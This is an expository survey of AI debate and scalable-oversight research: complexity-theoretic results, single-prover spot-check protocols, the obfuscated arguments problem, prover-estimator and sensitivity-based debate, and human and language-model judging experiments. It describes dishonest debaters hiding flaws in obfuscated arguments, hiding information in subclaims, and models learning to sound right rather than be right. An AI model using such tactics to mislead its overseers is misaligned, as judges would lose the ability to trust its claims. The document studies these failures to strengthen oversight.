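Hubinger, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), extended the comparison to proposals that aren't debates:

- In *amplification*, a model learns from a person who can consult the model while working. It may imitate the person's answers or seek the person's approval.
- In *recursive reward modelling*, a person with help from AI systems evaluates a new system's behaviour. A reward model learns to imitate these evaluations, and the new system trains on its scores.
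- In *market making*, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and a second looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Training stops when no argument can change it.

| Proposal | Original list | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
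| Imitative amplification or market making with pointers | R | R |

(R contains the problems that some program always answers correctly in finite time, with no limit on how long it takes. It lies between NEXP and RE.)

Hubinger's first proof for amplification had the person pass along the entire memory of a computation, which limited the proof to computations with polynomial-size memory. Within weeks, a reader pointed out that the person can instead ask about one memory cell at a time. The answer to "What does cell *j* contain at step *i*?" depends only on the answers to a few similar questions about step *i* − 1, so the person combines those answers and never sees the whole computation. Each question stays short even when the computation is exponentially long, because *i* and *j* have only polynomially many digits.

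All these entries are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its place in the table suggests. They also assume that the person can solve any problem in P and that training produces an optimal model.

A reader of Hubinger's post objected to the second assumption, arguing that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, no trained model can play the optimal strategies these proofs describe. Safety arguments that assume optimal play then don't show that the trained model is safe. The reply was that the gap is real but doesn't invalidate the proposals themselves, since researchers could look for guarantees that hold for imperfect play. Another reader pointed out that people may be unable to solve a problem in P because nobody has written the program.

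Hubinger called the proofs something like analogies that help show how powerful each proposal is in theory. The analogy is closest for debate, which reaches PSPACE by narrowing a disagreement to one point, as a debate between people should. The proofs for amplification and market making have a person simulate a computer one step at a time, which nobody expects to happen in practice. So the ranking gives little reason to choose market making over debate.

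### Can a single prover do it after all?

Chen and colleagues argue that debate requires too much, since it needs two AI systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. They therefore looked for relativising protocols with a single prover.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol can verify all *t*-step computations that may consult a random oracle if the verifier asks the oracle substantially fewer than *t* questions. This holds for any number of rounds, even if the prover has limited computing power.

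For example, suppose a program asks the engineer about 1,000 letters and outputs whether the number of fair ones is even, and the prover truthfully claims that it is. If the engineer's verdict on one random letter were different, the claim would be false, but the prover could still send the same messages. To keep the chances of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one within the usual limit of 1/3, the verifier has to ask her about at least 334 letters. In a debate, Alice would write out all 1,000 verdicts with a running count, Bob would point to the false entry, and the engineer would read one letter.

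This example is hard because a single verdict can change the result. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer leads the program to ask different questions later, the definition accounts for those questions. A single prover is enough for robust computations.

#### The spot-check

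In their simplest protocol, the prover runs the program and records every question to the engineer along with her answer. It hashes the record into a short fingerprint, which it sends to the verifier. The prover then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a record with this fingerprint that makes the program accept. The verifier then picks $2/\varepsilon$ random entries, asks the prover to reveal them, and asks the engineer the same questions. It accepts only if all her answers match the recorded ones.

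If at most a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is right anyway. If more are wrong, the chance that the spot-check misses all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

If ε = 0.05 and the verifier asks the engineer 40 questions, a record with more than 5% wrong answers passes with probability at most $0.95^{40}$, or about 12.9%. With 90 questions, the bound falls below 1%. Both bounds are the same whether the program consults her about a thousand letters or a million.

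The prover must send the fingerprint before the verifier picks which entries to check, or it could lie about all the others. A hash function doesn't bind a prover with unlimited computing power, so Chen and colleagues use a weaker kind of commitment against such provers.

In this version, the prover sends a *checksum* of the record. Many records share each checksum, but no two records close to the true one do. An interactive proof of proximity shows that the prover's record is close to the true one, and only one such record can match the checksum. This matters when later questions depend on earlier answers. Without the checksum, the prover could wait to see which entries the verifier wanted, then choose among many slightly wrong sets of early answers, each leading to different later questions.

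The checksum saves the engineer time but doesn't save computing time. For ε = 0.05 and a million answers, the length that Chen and colleagues suggest makes the checksum about four times as long as the record.

#### Oracles with algebraic structure

In the other case that Chen and colleagues solve, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial and answers questions at any point of a finite field. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the program's questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the prover for the values of both polynomials there, and asks the oracle a single question. As in sum-check, two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so one question almost certainly exposes a false record.

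This supplies what human judgment lacks. A database can be extended to a polynomial if someone can compute the extension's values, but the engineer still can't judge a letter with $x = 37$.

The table compares the four protocols up to constant and logarithmic factors, except where it gives $\log n$ rounds. Here *D* is the circuit's depth, *d* is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers, $2^{-\sigma}$ is the chance of accepting a false claim, and *n* is the length of the input.

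| Computation | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | Any prover | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
| Robust, with questions that depend on earlier answers | Any prover | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, with questions that depend on earlier answers | Polynomial-time provers | $1/\varepsilon$ | Constant |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | $\log n$ |

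(The third protocol only brings the chance of accepting a false claim below 1/2. More spot-checks reduce it further.)

#### Which assumptions are easier to meet

Chen and colleagues are right that debate gives no protection when neither debater tells the truth. But the theorem gives a reason to expect an honest debater, because it shows that honesty wins under optimal play, so training debaters to win should favour honesty. Training may not find the winning strategy, however. A single-prover protocol avoids this problem because its soundness doesn't depend on the prover's training.

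But robustness is demanding because it has to hold for every input. Suppose a program uses human judgments of 1,000 letters to output whether most are fair. It is robust with ε = 0.05 if, for example, the share of fair letters never falls between 44% and 56%. If the share can be 50.1%, the program isn't robust.

Chen and colleagues' contract example also fails the condition in its plain form. The task is to confirm that every passage is correct, so one bad passage in 1,000 should change the result. They suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people about each passage and taking the majority answer. Suppose 11 people judge each passage and always agree. Changing any five of the 11,000 answers then leaves the result the same, but changing six answers about the same passage can alter it. This makes ε about 0.00045, and the spot-check needs 4,400 questions. That is fewer than 11,000,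 but more than four times the number of passages. One question they leave open is how to make tasks robust through redundancy.

Human inconsistency is a further problem because the proof that true claims pass assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If the engineer's verdicts differ from the honest prover's record on one letter in 20, all 40 answers match only about 13% of the time, so she usually rejects a true claim. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then have to ask more questions to tell an honest prover from a dishonest one.

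The protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, including how the human judgments combine into a result. An engineer who wants to know whether a program is well designed has no such description. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem too, along with testing their protocols on realistic tasks. For now, the engineer could use a spot-check to confirm that the great majority of the program's letters are fair, but she needs a critic who will show her any unfair letter to find out whether all of them are fair.

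## Theorems for debaters with limited computing power

An opponent helps the judge reject a false argument only if the opponent can find its flaw. When both debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can split a false claim into so many steps that neither can efficiently find the wrong step, although both know there is one. Barnes and Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* in 2020, after dishonest debaters had used the tactic in their team's debates on physics questions.

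Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number *X* and none from *X* up to its square root. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Alice can keep splitting whichever range he picks, about a thousand times, until a single candidate is left. If Bob guesses at every split, his chance of ending at a real factor is about $2^{-1000}$.

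Bob could present the test and a proof that it works. Alice can then reply that his proof contains a mistake, though she can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error. Nearly every step the judge checks in either argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably resolve this particular case, because the proof behind the test is much easier than factoring.

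Their general recipe is harder to spot. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that both debaters consider 50% likely, and asserts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if it isn't. She then defends each assertion with a new statement. For "*A*" she picks *B* and asserts "if *B*, then *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". If *A* is true, both are true. If *A* is false, the first is false when *B* is true, and the second is false when *B* is false. The tenth level has 1,024 assertions. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be it.

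A judge can't solve the problem by ruling against every long argument, because honest arguments can look the same. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying, and they give a few examples. They also wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. With less than half expanded, these already had about 30 claims, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

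### Why more rounds do not help

Suppose an AI system, Alice, solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only another AI system can follow, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. The full argument has a million steps. With two rounds, Alice could write the 1,000 large steps, Bob could point to a wrong one, and Alice could expand only that one, so she would write 2,000 steps. But if Bob can't tell which large step is wrong, he has to check the expansion of every one, which is a million steps.

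The same happens at any depth. If Alice splits each claim into *q* parts and the debate goes down *d* levels, there are $q^d$ final claims. If only one is false and Bob guesses at each level, he reaches it with probability $q^{-d}$, so he needs about $q^d$ debates to find it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can solve only problems in P, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a randomized verifier can check a single written proof. The opponent and the extra rounds then establish nothing beyond what a single written message could.

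*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to make the rounds useful again by adding an isolated copy of Alice. Bob makes up a problem of the same kind whose answer he knows, for example by multiplying two primes of his own, and asks the copy where the factors lie. If the copy claims an answer and gets it wrong, Bob has shown that Alice claims knowledge she lacks. But Bob can't always make such problems. For example, the only known way to find an input whose cryptographic hash starts with 100 zeros is to try about $2^{100}$ inputs. The copy can also say that it doesn't know, which proves little unless Bob can show that his problem is no harder than Alice's.

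### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the splitting. In *doubly-efficient debate*, Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then redo every step and find the wrong one with little more work than the argument takes. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. For RSA-2048, Alice would have to write a line for each of about $10^{308}$ possible factors, so she can't make her argument.

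If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol is the single-step check with an oracle. Real verdicts vary, so the argument has no single correct record. Suppose people call each of 1,000 letters fair 60% of the time. If Alice could choose what to record, she could write "fair" 1,000 times, and Bob couldn't call any one entry wrong. The protocol for noisy judgment therefore leaves each entry to chance. It treats the argument as a program of *T* steps, some of which ask a person a yes-or-no question. Alice claims that the program outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and Bob says that it doesn't. Each step takes one round:

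1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the record so far.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each name a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The entry is "yes" if the result is at most Alice's stated probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob may abort if he thinks that her probability is wrong.

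If Bob aborts, the judge asks people that one question many times. Alice loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her figure, and wins otherwise. If Bob never aborts, the last entry decides the debate.

Suppose Alice states 0.70 and the copies name 0.82 and 0.35. The sum is 1.17, which leaves 0.17, so the entry is "yes". If Alice's copy always named 0.82, the result would still be uniformly random, because Bob's number is. But if her copy could see his number first, it could choose the entry. Isolation is what makes the coin fair. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the proof by computer, and that version takes its random numbers from outside.)

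In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because she estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob aborts there, human raters judge that study, and nobody has to read the rest of the review.

A true claim passes with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. A majority vote over 231 independent runs brings the chance of a wrong verdict below 1%.

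#### The Lipschitz condition

Bob can't detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities, and over many steps these errors could add up to a wrong result. The theorem therefore requires the program to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the chance of a "yes" answer to each question changes by at most δ, the program's chance of outputting "yes" changes by less than *K*δ.

For a program that asks 1,000 questions and follows the majority, *K* is about 5 if people answer "yes" to each question with probability 2/3. *K* is about 1,000 if the program instead requires every answer to be "yes" and people are certain to give that answer. In that case, lowering the probability of each "yes" to 99.9% cuts the program's chance of outputting "yes" to about 37%.

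The number of human answers the judge needs grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves effort only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. Like the robustness condition on single-prover proofs, this limit excludes long chains of noisy judgments that must all be correct, such as checking a contract in which every passage has to be right. The protocol can handle such a contract only if people always give the same verdict on a given passage.

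For a fixed *K*, the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But with the constants in the published proof, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter analysis could probably reduce that number a great deal.

The larger difficulty is that Alice has to write everything down. An AI system may have learned a shortcut from its training data that it can run in a few steps, but a version people could check might be as long as the data itself.

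### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to splitting claims, but Bob only has to say how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the flaw. They first published the protocol in 2025. Three of them later found an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

Alice, the *prover*, splits the current claim into *q* subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks one subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or right.

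The rewards depend on whether Bob contradicts himself. When Alice splits the chosen subclaim, the protocol draws a set of answers from his new estimates and works out what they imply for that subclaim. If the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she named, she gains and he loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. In the last round, a human judgment replaces his new estimates. The protocol asks Alice the last question without the debate in her context, so she can't adapt her answer to the debate. She also gets a small reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's opening estimate.

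Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and the human judges it next, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares her to a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function, which is probably full of bugs, though even the programmer may not know where they are.

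Bob could use the same trick against a true claim. If the claim rests on 100 subclaims that must all be true, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, he is wrong by only one percentage point. The protocol therefore needs *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. An argument with 100 subclaims that must all be true has ρ = 100.

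If Bob denies a true claim, he must eventually switch to the truth or face the human judgment. Because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, an honest Alice then wins back more than she lost earlier. Only the guarantee for true claims requires stability. If Alice defends a false claim with an unstable argument, Bob can still keep her average reward down.

#### What the guarantee covers

Bob's winning estimates depend on how Alice plays. The theorem therefore describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

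At such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly. This is an average over a distribution of questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular one. The argument must also be stable, and Alice must know the answer to every subclaim. Each of these conditions can fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 95% accuracy is guaranteed only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600.

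The proof shows that good estimates exist but gives no practical way to find them. It constructs them by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. This requires knowing the truth, so training would have to find good estimates some other way. The bound on Bob's work also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and about $10^{89}$ for 99.

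Replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. It rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. Irving told another reader that Bob also has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may know where the flaw is and steer the debate away from it.

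### Fractional block sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits the claim and states an answer for each subclaim. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it. At the bottom level, a human judges the one remaining claim.

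The measure of sensitivity comes from the theory of query complexity. Call a set of Alice's answers a *block* if reversing all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each answer *i* a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every block } B.$$

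Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability $t_i/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the same number as in the stability condition. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. The block has weight at least 1, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the round figure of 4, which is the two thirds of papers that Alice claims divided by the one sixth that would have to change sides. If the claim is false and Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that Alice lied about it is therefore about 1/4.

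If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the result. Each of the 50 answers is a block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Lies needed if the claim is false | ρ | ρ³ (three levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

Now suppose the verdict on each paper rests on 99 further claims of the same kind, and each of those on 99 more. There are $99^3$ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4 at every level, Bob follows a lie all the way down with probability at least 1/64, so he needs about 64 runs to catch Alice. After 293 runs, he has caught her with probability at least 99%. An honest Alice never loses a run, so Bob can reject her claim after a single loss.

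The debaters agree on a limit for ρ beforehand. With a limit of 4, Alice loses if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, even if that count is correct. She then has to find a more robust argument for the claim.

#### Dominant strategies

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honest play as a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice always wins if she has an argument with low enough sensitivity and can answer every subclaim. Bob's sampling works against every Alice on every question, so unlike the estimator, he doesn't have to adapt to her. The term slightly overstates the strength of Bob's strategy, because if he knew which paper was a lie, he would do better to name it than to sample.

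Bob needs to know only how the answers combine into a conclusion. He doesn't need to know anything about the papers, so Alice gains nothing from knowing more than he does. For majority votes, a short computer program could play his part, but for a general rule there may be up to $2^q$ blocks, which makes the weights hard to compute. The protocol is therefore close to the spot-check of a single prover, which covers robust computations, and a trusted random number generator could replace the opponent with little loss.

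Human inconsistency is a problem here, as it is with the spot-check. If the human judge misjudges one claim in 100, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 runs.

### Why depth becomes a cost

No protocol can do much better on these problems if human judgment is a black box. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves this even for a Bob who is honest, works together with the judge and sees the whole tree of claims. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the bottom claims are all different, the two of them must together make at least

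$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

queries to human judgment to be wrong with probability at most ε. For ρ = 4, three levels and an error of 1%, that is 63 queries.

The reason is much the same as for the one rejected letter among $2^{100}$. With fewer queries, they will probably miss some set of bottom claims whose reversal would change the answer at the top.

The bound counts both the judge's questions and Bob's predictions of human verdicts. Bob could therefore save the judge work by screening the runs himself and showing her only one that Alice lost, but he would still have to search for it.

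If debaters have unlimited computing power, each extra level adds one exchange, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge reads only about log *n* bits however long the debate is. For debaters who can't find the flaw, each extra level multiplies the work by ρ, so ten levels with ρ = 4 take about a million runs. That can still be far fewer than the number of claims at the bottom level, but it gives designers a reason to keep debates shallow.

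In the comparison of the three protocols below, *T* is the number of steps in the full argument, *d* is the number of levels and *n* is the length of the question.

| | Doubly-efficient debate (noisy judgment) | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-based debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems it covers | The full argument is short enough to write out, and *K* is small | Alice can split the claim into a few stable subclaims and answer all of them | The same |
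| Guarantee | On every question, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5 | At a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice is right on most questions | On every question, an honest Alice always wins, and a dishonest one loses each run with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ |
| Rounds | *T* | About *d* | *d* per run |
| Judge's effort | Order $K^2$ human answers | One human judgment per debate, with order $\rho^d$ debates for a useful training signal | One human judgment per run, with order $\rho^d \log n$ runs |
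| Use of isolated copies | To supply the random numbers | To answer the last question | None |

None of them works when the judge is consistently wrong about some kind of question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to stop debaters from hiding information in the subclaims.

A protocol would have to use something other than black-box answers to get past the lower bound. Sum-check does this, but it doesn't work when human judgment is involved. Barnes hopes for a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw, so that the judge could trust long, fragile arguments in those cases. For example, a mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma about prime numbers is right, but can't tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048.

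Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For the insurance program, Alice would supply a machine-checked proof that it never pays a claim twice, and the debate would be about whether the program's letters are generally fair.

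## Experiments comparing debate and consultancy

Since 2022, researchers have run these protocols with ordinary people and language models in place of the theorems' ideal players, usually without training the models to debate. In most of these experiments, a judge reads a debate or questions a consultant, then chooses between two answers to a question, one of which is right, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

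### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had human debaters argue about its questions, and neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer exchanges and stronger debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the consultant had an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

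With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The main reason seems to be that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the models more persuasive. The debaters and consultants wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The judges again couldn't see the story.

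| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the language-model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In debates, pooling several human judges' verdicts on the same question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, so the human judges did not all make mistakes on the same questions.

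Both experiments marked genuine quotations from the story as verified. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges did worse when the debaters couldn't quote, because a debater with a wrong answer could then make up details to support it. A verified quotation works much like the last step of a debate in the theorems, where the judge checks one small fact directly.

Debate probably succeeded partly because the judge couldn't read the story, since two debaters with opposite aims bring out more of the text than one consultant who wants to hide half of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat a judge answering without help only on the tasks where the debaters could read an article and the judge couldn't. On mathematics,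 logic and science questions with nothing hidden, its advantage over the unaided judge was small or absent.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already have opinions, unlike an unfamiliar story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions.

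Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from the judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64% to 71% after debate and fell from 63% to 56% after consultancy. The sceptics improved under both protocols, by 7 points with debate and 5 with consultancy, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

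Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study in which the judges could see everything the debaters could. Its 507 participants judged statements about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

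This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so its members would have improved by almost nine points if they had tossed a coin after reading the debate. The two groups' final scores also differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other.

The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of language-model judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing. Judges who already know most of the answers have little to gain from a debate, and the debater arguing for the wrong answer can still persuade them to abandon a correct one.

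### Is assigned consultancy a fair baseline?

In all the consultancies described so far, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. A judge who always believes such a consultant is right 50% of the time, however accurate the consultant's own answers would be. If the consultant instead defended its own answer, and that answer was right on 90% of questions, the same judge would be right 90% of the time.

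Rahman and colleagues' data show how much this matters. Averaged over all sessions, their judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. If judges always behaved this way, their accuracy with a consultant who is right in a share *p* of cases would be

$$0.37 + 0.47p.$$

With *p* = 1/2, this gives the 60% that the study reports. With *p* = 0.7, it equals debate's 70%, and with a better consultant it is higher. Debate's ten-point advantage therefore depends on the researchers' choice to set *p* = 1/2 in the consultancy.

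Michael and colleagues chose the even split to represent a worst case of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the standard training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, a model may learn to sound right instead of being right. Making a consultant defend a falsehood tests how well judges cope with that. The 84% and the 37% are also rough counterparts of completeness and soundness, so assigned consultancy is a reasonable test of whether a liar can convince the judge. It is a much weaker guide to how often someone like the engineer would be right if she relied on a model that usually gives its honest opinion, which is how most people use these systems.

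Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested *open* consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, one debater picks its own answer and an opponent defends the other. Judges followed this debater less often than they followed the consultant. They were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the debater's answer was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong, so the better protocol depends on how often the model is wrong.

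Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar pattern with people. They told 192 participants that a model was usually but not always correct, and had them question it about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who only talked to it reached 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both answers reached 73%, not a significant improvement overall. The second group did better on the questions the model got wrong, but that comparison was not planned in advance.

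Neither group did better than someone who simply accepted the model's answer. In a second experiment, 106 people saw a model's answer and argument and then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question. Half also had a list of things to look up, which the same model had written. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, and the model alone again reached 75%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when they were wrong.

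Open consultancy can also be too easy to beat. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, used it to mean a setup in which the consultant is trained to convince the judge of whatever it chooses to say. Recchia and colleagues point out that neither they nor Kenton's team trained their consultants, and that even this weaker version was hard to beat reliably.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used open consultancy as the baseline and let the judge see everything except the correct solution. Their tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids.

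One copy of a strong model, the *proposer*, writes a solution. In consultancy, the proposer then defends it. In debate, a second copy, the *critic*, first reads the solution and states whether it is correct, and then the two exchange arguments. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The two copies are not strictly opposed, because the critic can agree with the proposer and both can win.

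The score is *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 0.140 |
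| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 0.140 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 0.014 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.002 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A proposer's defence makes a judge more willing to accept both good and bad solutions, but a critic can give a concrete reason to reject a bad one, such as an input that makes the program fail.

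Two conditions separate these three pairings from the other two. The critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the solution. For gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair, the difference was close to zero. The judge also has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem for itself. In the three successful pairings, the judge did this in 91–100% of the full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For the Qwen3-4B judge, the rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in debates.

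Whether debate helped depended on the critic's lead over the judge. A more obvious measure, whether the debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, did not predict the result, because this was true of all the debater models, including the two for which debate didn't help. There are only five pairings, and both conditions failed on the same two, so the data can't show whether one condition would be enough without the other.

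The size of the gain also depends heavily on the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the debates by Qwen3.5-122B and changed only the judge or its prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example, which the simpler prompt left out.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
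| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

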